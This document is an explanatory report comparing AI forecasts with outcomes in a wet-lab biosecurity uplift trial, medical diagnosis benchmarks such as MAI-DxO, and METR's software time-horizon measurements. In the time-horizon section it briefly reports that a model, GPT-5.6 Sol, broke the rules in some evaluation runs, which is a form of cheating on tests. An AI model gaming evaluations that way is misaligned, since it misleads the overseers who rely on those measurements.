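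### Who predicted the trial best

Before the results were known, the 77 people in the institute's later survey predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their median forecasts with the outcome:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
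| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, though the order stayed the same in most of Parry and colleagues' checks.

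The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged on how much AI would help. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters' medians imply 2 times. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives a best estimate of 1.3 times for the three core tasks. The virologists' main mistake seems to have been overestimating beginners, with or without AI, but the model's estimate is too uncertain to show that they understood AI's effect better than the superforecasters did.

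In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected less AI progress than the experts and were less accurate. In this trial they again expected less, but were more accurate. A general tendency to expect little change would explain both results, so their success here isn't strong evidence that they understand AI in laboratories especially well.

When 65 of the forecasters answered a follow-up survey after seeing the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If Active Site repeated the trial, they expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%.

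### Why good answers didn't produce good results

The VCT gives AI a clear question written by a virologist, but a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, judge whether the advice is right, and then carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that the participants had trouble with several of these steps. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images matter in much of the VCT. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

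The models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and notebooks, focusing on a computer-only planning step in one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as completing this step correctly. The researchers found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that the AI models had often given wrong advice. Twelve people went on to complete the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice.

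The explanation matters for forecasting because AI advice can improve much faster than people's manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants, and they handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore show a larger benefit, and the forecast of 7% for 2026 may be too low.

SecureBio scientists also dispute how much protection inexperience gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks or months, and that only expert judgment takes years. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Active Site had expected to be hard for beginners. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks in the eight weeks,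 so basic skills were not enough for most participants.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI helps more with thinking than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. According to the review, people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. If so, a trial of novices could underestimate how much AI helps the people most capable of misusing it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found heavy use of AI among working scientists but less benefit in the laboratory.

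Developers have started to test skills closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI must interpret raw data from routine experiments. Older benchmarks often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which can be clearer than what scientists see in practice. Measuring how much AI helps people with this work would still require a trial with human participants.

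### When to build safeguards

A company that had timed its safeguards to the median forecast would have had them ready about five years after AI matched the top team of virologists. The trial suggests the delay would have done little harm at first, because mid-2025 models didn't help novices much. But the company could not have known that in advance, and it would have had no safeguards as the models improved.

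Even an accurate median forecast is a poor deadline for building a safeguard, because the event has a 50% chance of coming sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031, and the safeguard takes a year to build. A company that wants to be 90% sure of having the safeguard in time has to start by the end of 2026, four years earlier than if it planned around the median.

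Waiting for a trial to prove the danger can also take too long. According to an article by one of the trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. The article recommends running such trials about every six months and building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. If a trial finds a problem, companies can strengthen the safeguards on models they run themselves. They can't do that for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so METR's argument for relying on later trials doesn't hold for such models.

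## Medical diagnosis, where use lags behind test results

AI succeeded at mathematics and virology years earlier than forecasters expected, but the best-known forecast about AI in medicine predicted success too soon. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would soon surpass them. Nine years later, radiologists were still in high demand. AI now beats doctors on some difficult tests of diagnosis, but a high score doesn't mean that a hospital can use the system safely or that patients would benefit.

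### Reading scans and replacing radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who specialize in medical imaging, such as X-rays and MRI scans. A doctor in training recalled in The New Republic that Hinton called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists. Hinton's reason was that a network can get far more experience than a person. Quotations often omit his hedge, which a commenter in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* slightly paraphrased as saying that it might take ten years, but there were plenty of radiologists already. The ten-year period also ended, in November 2026.

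The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton made his prediction, separates it from the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction should also be split into whether AI will read scans better than radiologists and whether it will replace them, since the first could happen without the second.

The forecast was wrong about jobs. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. One hospital and one projection don't describe the whole labor market, but neither suggests that AI is replacing radiologists.

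Staff numbers don't measure who reads scans better, though, and the 2016 remark didn't specify which scans or which radiologists, so that part of the forecast is hard to score. In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (quoted in The Decoder).

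Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Suppose reading scans is 40% of a radiologist's work on each patient, and the rest is procedures and advising other doctors. If AI halves the reading time, each patient takes 20% less work, and a radiologist can handle 25% more patients. If cheaper scans then lead doctors to send 25% more patients for imaging, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

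Following Hinton's advice would have been harmful because radiologists take so long to train. The New Republic's writer was a third-year college student in 2016 and only in the second year of residency, the hospital stage of training, in 2024. If medical schools had stopped admitting future radiologists in 2016, the shortage would have begun years later and taken as long to fix. Acting too early on Hinton's forecast could have left patients without doctors, whereas building biosecurity safeguards too early mostly wastes money.

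### A test that makes doctors ask questions

Besides reading images, doctors making a diagnosis have to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. Most earlier comparisons used multiple-choice questions that supplied all the relevant facts. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

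On October 22, 2026, King's colleagues published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues described the test in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each begins with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, failing lungs and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The doctor or AI can then ask questions, order specific tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

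A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when a player specifically asks for it. Players often asked for tests that the published case didn't mention. In early trials the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", which hinted that the player was on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had it invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

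Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. A score of at least 4 counts as correct, meaning the patient's care would be largely the same. Doctors independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, usually because they thought it had been too strict. The evaluation also adds up costs, at $300 per visit plus a US hospital price for each test, which penalizes ordering every test.

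MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks for mistakes. The panel then agrees on its next step.

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case from the Science paper in which this helped. A patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague diagnosis with several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, which suggested scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

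The panel added little to the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 model, which in the 2025 version solved 78.6% of the cases alone and 81.9% with the standard panel. It made a larger difference to cost, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. Most of the best system's diagnostic skill therefore came from a general-purpose model, which is some evidence that broad training can carry over to a specialized field.

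### Who the doctors were

In the Science study, MAI-DxO identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

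The 2025 version did not let its 21 physicians look anything up, because the original cases were online. An obvious criticism was that doctors normally can. Allowing reference materials raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind MAI-DxO.

The choice of experts is a bigger limitation. Of the 21 physicians in the 2025 version, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but the cases covered all of medicine, and a family doctor would usually refer many of them to a specialist. The best physician scored 41%. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison, and the Science study didn't include specialist teams either. The virology test set a higher standard by giving virologists questions in their own areas of strength. MAI-DxO has outperformed generalists working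 alone, which matters most where patients have no specialist to see.

Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the answers in training, since the journal had published them. To check, the 2025 study held back the 56 newest cases until the system was finished. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on the new cases as on the older ones, so memorization can't explain much of its lead.

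### From simulated cases to patients

Every patient in the 304 hard cases is seriously or puzzlingly ill, so a system that always suspects a rare disease can do well on them and still cause trouble in an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

Suppose an AI system detects 90% of patients who have a certain disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its warnings are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 have it, the system flags 9 correctly and 99 wrongly, so only about 8% of its warnings are right. The system is equally accurate in both groups, but in the second it sends 99 people for tests they don't need.

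The gatekeeper is also easier to question than a real patient, because it answers in clinical language from a file that doctors have already put together. Real patients forget things, describe them badly or hide them. Beginners in the Active Site laboratory trial similarly had to describe a problem well before AI could help. The simulation also counts the price of a test but not the pain, risk or delay.

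Another study, published in Science in April 2026, used real emergency department records. Early in a visit, when little information was available, an AI model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians, according to Science's news report, quoted by Human Progress. The model worked from text alone, whereas doctors also use images, sounds and a patient's manner, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who wasn't involved in the study, called such a system "possibly ready for prime time" but said hospitals still had to work out how to use it in ways that improve care.

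| Cases | AI | Physicians | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard published cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Hard published cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |
| Early emergency records (April study) | about 67% | 50–55% | 12–17 points |

The AI's lead is smaller on cases closer to everyday work, which suggests that the 47-point lead would be a poor estimate of what a hospital would gain. The comparison is not conclusive, because the April study used a different system, different doctors and a different definition of success.

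Doctors could also use AI as an adviser. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot did better on several patient-care tasks and made safer decisions than physicians without one. They also spent more time on each case. If the same happens in daily practice, AI could improve care without reducing the number of doctors a hospital needs.

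Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but hasn't given a start date. The patients will talk with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The test would show whether the system can handle real conversations. Showing that it makes patients healthier would require a further trial in which some doctors act on its advice and others work without it.

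### The argument that adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this kind of delay in much of the economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that adoption lags decades behind innovation where mistakes are dangerous. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that will either save or destroy humanity.

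One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After failures like this, it is sensible for a hospital to wait for evidence from its own wards, even if a new system has excellent test results.

Several other things delay the use of AI in medicine, and raising MAI-DxO's score from 83% to 93% would not resolve them. A regulator may have to approve the system, and someone has to be legally responsible when its diagnosis is wrong. The hospital has to decide when doctors see the AI's opinion and what they should do if they disagree with it.

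The argument allows for AI to be highly capable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned readers who had adopted its view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not understand it. Kapoor and colleagues, writing with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, are more explicit. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of its effects more than capability does. They contrast this with technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies. They also don't treat the current delays as fixed, and want institutions to reform.

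*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of drug development, where AI may speed up discovery while clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI makes discovery four times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to nine, a saving of 25%. Even instant discovery would leave eight years. Larger savings have to come from redesigning the trials, the kind of reform Neely favors.

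They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. This is a separate reason for caution, because it concerns what AI can do and not how fast people adopt it. Diagnosis includes both kinds of task. A published case has an accepted answer, so a program can check whether an AI got it right. But whether a doctor was right to wait a week before ordering a scan may stay unclear for months, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

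Radiology supports the adoption argument less than it seems to. Hospitals may have kept their radiologists because adoption is slow or because AI still couldn't do enough of the job, and staff numbers are consistent with both explanations. MAI-DxO could provide a better test. If it does well with patients in Boston and hospitals still take a decade to use it widely, slow adoption will be the more likely explanation.

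### How far the argument reaches

One critic, theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually be able to do everything humans can. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any task that AI still can't do, then train the next model on the recordings. If this worked for every task, including managing other AI systems, AI could do much of the organizational work that now slows its adoption. It would have less effect on delays that don't come from a shortage of skill, such as the five years or more it takes to run a trial that measures five-year survival.

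Another objection is that although hospitals will be slow to adopt AI, this may not limit AI itself. A company that builds AI can use a new model for its own programming and research without waiting for a medical regulator or a clinical trial. Slow adoption elsewhere could reduce its revenue, and so its budget for computing, but wouldn't stop it from using its best models internally. AI could then become much more capable while having little visible effect on medicine. If a hospital's trial takes a year or two, it could produce good evidence about a system that its maker has already replaced.

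## Software engineering and the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasters follow software engineering closely because AI companies can use new models for their own programming right away. Their best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete. METR, which publishes these estimates, put the horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By November 2026, the best models had reached about a working week.

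### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects software tasks that a program can score. The shortest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. A longer one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.
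2. Skilled engineers do the tasks while METR times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
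5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. METR plots these against the model's release date.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. The formula gives it an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 36% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

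Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work a task requires. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR measured a larger gap, which suggests that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for AI. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

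A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it works on them. The AI usually completes these tasks several times faster than people do.

### The trend from 2019 to 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

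METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. The trend since 2019 was unchanged, but the recent trend looked faster, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old task set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Part of the difference came from the choice of tasks, and METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

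METR (2026) then corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Estimated recent growth is therefore somewhat slower. A doubling time of roughly 105 days since 2024 is a reasonable middle figure.

| Model | METR first reported | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
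| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first three rows use the January estimates, which were made before the correction. METR called the result for Mythos Preview "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

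METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to a report by The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, the same rate that an earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, had found. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains) made up a sizable share of spending on computing, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

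### Extrapolating to a month and a year

Kwa and colleagues also estimated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to start being useful. Their central estimate was mid-2029, though they noted that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 could bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026.

The calculation can be repeated with newer numbers. If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, reaching 167 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.0.

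| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | March 2028 | April 2030 |

The two growth rates give dates one year apart for month-long tasks and two years apart for year-long tasks, because the gap grows with each doubling. An error in the starting point matters less for distant targets, because it moves every date in a column by the same amount. The dates in the 105-day column move about three months later if the horizon in March 2026 was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, and about six months earlier if it was 55 hours.

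Both forecast dates for AI completing tasks that take a person a working month are earlier than mid-2029. This is true even of the date that assumes the length of tasks AI can complete goes back to doubling every seven months, because AI's rapid progress up to the spring of 2026 had already put it ahead of that pace.

From the same starting point, the horizon would be 29 hours in September 2026 at the slower rate and 54 hours at the faster one. GPT-6 Astra was in use by then, and its horizon of about 40 hours falls between these figures. The comparison is rough because the 40-hour estimate comes from a newer set of tasks and the 16-hour estimate was a lower limit.

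### How forecasts of the horizon have done

The first notable forecast to miss was too optimistic. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably strong arguments that very fast progress could bring a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The best models had reached two or three hours by then. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much.

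Five months later, Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised that a little in case the recent speed-up was real. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the estimate to over 100 hours. The 40 hours reported in November are at the top of Cotra's first range but well short of the revised figure. The correction may have been too large, although a month remained and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure a horizon of 100 hours.

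Forecasts of the 80% horizon went out of date faster. In April and May 2026, median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, published on May 8, was 3 hours 6 minutes, so AI had already roughly reached the level forecast for December. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter of its 50% horizon, as with earlier models, it is between 7 and 10 hours, or two to three times the forecast.

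These forecasters had a clear trend and were predicting less than a year ahead, but their estimates could still be wrong by a factor of two or three. When a quantity doubles every 105 days, a forecast that gets the trend right but is half a year late is wrong by a factor of more than three.

### Few long tasks and wide ranges

The estimates are least certain for the best models, because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for them. METR notes that no task in its early 2026 set took more than 30 hours. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took at least eight hours, and estimated the length of the others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the lengths of 29% of all the tasks are expert estimates.

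Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Only five tasks in the set took 16 hours or more, so one extra success changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR warns on its page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating is another source of error. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which the model broke the rules.

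METR's main answer is that the trend is more certain than any single point on it. If the tasks at some length are too easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the growth between models stays about the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the human completion times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

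The check does not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did this, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer, and the length of tasks AI can complete would be growing faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

Longer tasks are also expensive to time. METR usually has about four people attempt a task. Four attempts at a task that takes a working month would require 668 hours of paid work, more than a quarter of the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues used for their whole study. So future time horizons will probably depend even more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

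### Whether each doubling is an equal step

The newsletter Understanding AI describes GPT-5's three-hour tasks as 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's two-second tasks. The ratio is correct for the time humans take to do the tasks, but it is less clear that difficulty grows in proportion to time, or that each doubling of task length is an equally large advance.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that with the human time. The assumption held for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,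 although both are tenfold increases.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the flat region is far below the task lengths that matter now. But few people had noticed it on the plot, and a similar flat or steep region could exist among tasks of 50 or 500 hours, for which there is little data. Their own scale doesn't settle the question either, because it has no natural unit and equal steps on it may not be equal gains in what AI can usefully do.

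Cotra gives a reason to expect that, beyond some length, longer tasks won't be much harder for AI. People can use a written plan to divide a month-long project into parts, but they can't easily share the work of debugging a single failing test, because each step depends on the one before. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies managing others. Its time horizon would then go from two working weeks to unlimited with little further improvement in the AI itself.

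Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. METR tries to exclude tasks that divide too easily. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. This rule is harder to apply to a large software project, in which some parts are separate and others affect each other.

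METR also reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. This supports describing past growth in doublings, but Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI could have an infinite horizon, which no finite number of doublings would reach.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, contain everything needed to do them, and have a program to score the result. Real engineers often have to work out what a customer wants, coordinate with colleagues and avoid breaking a system that other people are using.

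Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But its success rate had risen about as fast on both, so messiness seemed to delay progress without stopping it. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and AI does substantially worse when METR judges the overall quality of the work instead.

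In its November update, METR tested this more directly with tasks that require judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results fit the explanation that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Since METR has only just added these tasks, it is too early to tell whether AI is improving at them more slowly or just started from a lower level.

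Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest claim about the gap, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the horizon expected from METR's trend is 33 times the one measured at OpenAI and 41 times the one measured at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. The expected horizons are estimates converted from scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But a factor of 33 is still large, equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of 105 days.

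METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A one-week horizon in programming therefore doesn't imply a one-week horizon in law or management. METR makes the same point, and warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job with an eight-hour day.

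### Compared with an expert engineer

METR times skilled engineers who have about five years of experience on average but are new to each project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve real problems from METR's own software. AI did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio applied to a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours, a maintainer would finish it in 53 minutes to 3.2 hours. METR therefore recommends thinking of its tasks as work for a new employee or a freelancer.

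The horizon also doesn't compare AI's success rate with a person's. In the 2025 study, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the two sets that contain the longer tasks, and METR used only the successful ones to set the lengths. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account raises AI's horizons by 28% to 47%, because the recorded times understate how hard the tasks are for people.

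*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes drawing a success curve for people as well as for AI, and defining the horizon as the task length at which the AI's curve falls below the human one. The result depends heavily on which people are used for comparison. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years, but if well-paid experts could do about twice as well as METR's engineers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in one can greatly shift the point where they cross. The estimated date when AI matches people changed less, from early 2026 to late 2026.

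Reliability also matters, since an engineer who fails half the time needs someone to check everything. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about five minutes, while Ord's curve gives 14 minutes. Both estimates extrapolate too far from the data to be trusted. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

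A one-week horizon is good evidence that AI can often complete a self-contained project that would take a capable freelancer a week, and that the AI would probably take less time. To find out whether AI exceeds expert engineers, METR would have to compare it with people working on software they already know. The software's maintainers would also have to decide which changes they would accept, without knowing who wrote them.

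## Tests of AI against professionals across many occupations

To test whether AI exceeds experts broadly, and not only in fields such as programming, researchers have to compare it with professionals on work from many occupations. OpenAI's GDPval uses office tasks from 44 occupations, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects. In late 2025 the best AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval but failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index. Researchers can also combine many existing tests into one scale and estimate where human experts would fall on it.

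### Office tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). For each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is at least 60% digital. People in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and about five reviewers checked each task. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product that takes a professional seven hours on average to make. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote for a client from a pricing spreadsheet.

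For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's, without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and the output of xAI's Grok occasionally included the name "Grok". Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model.

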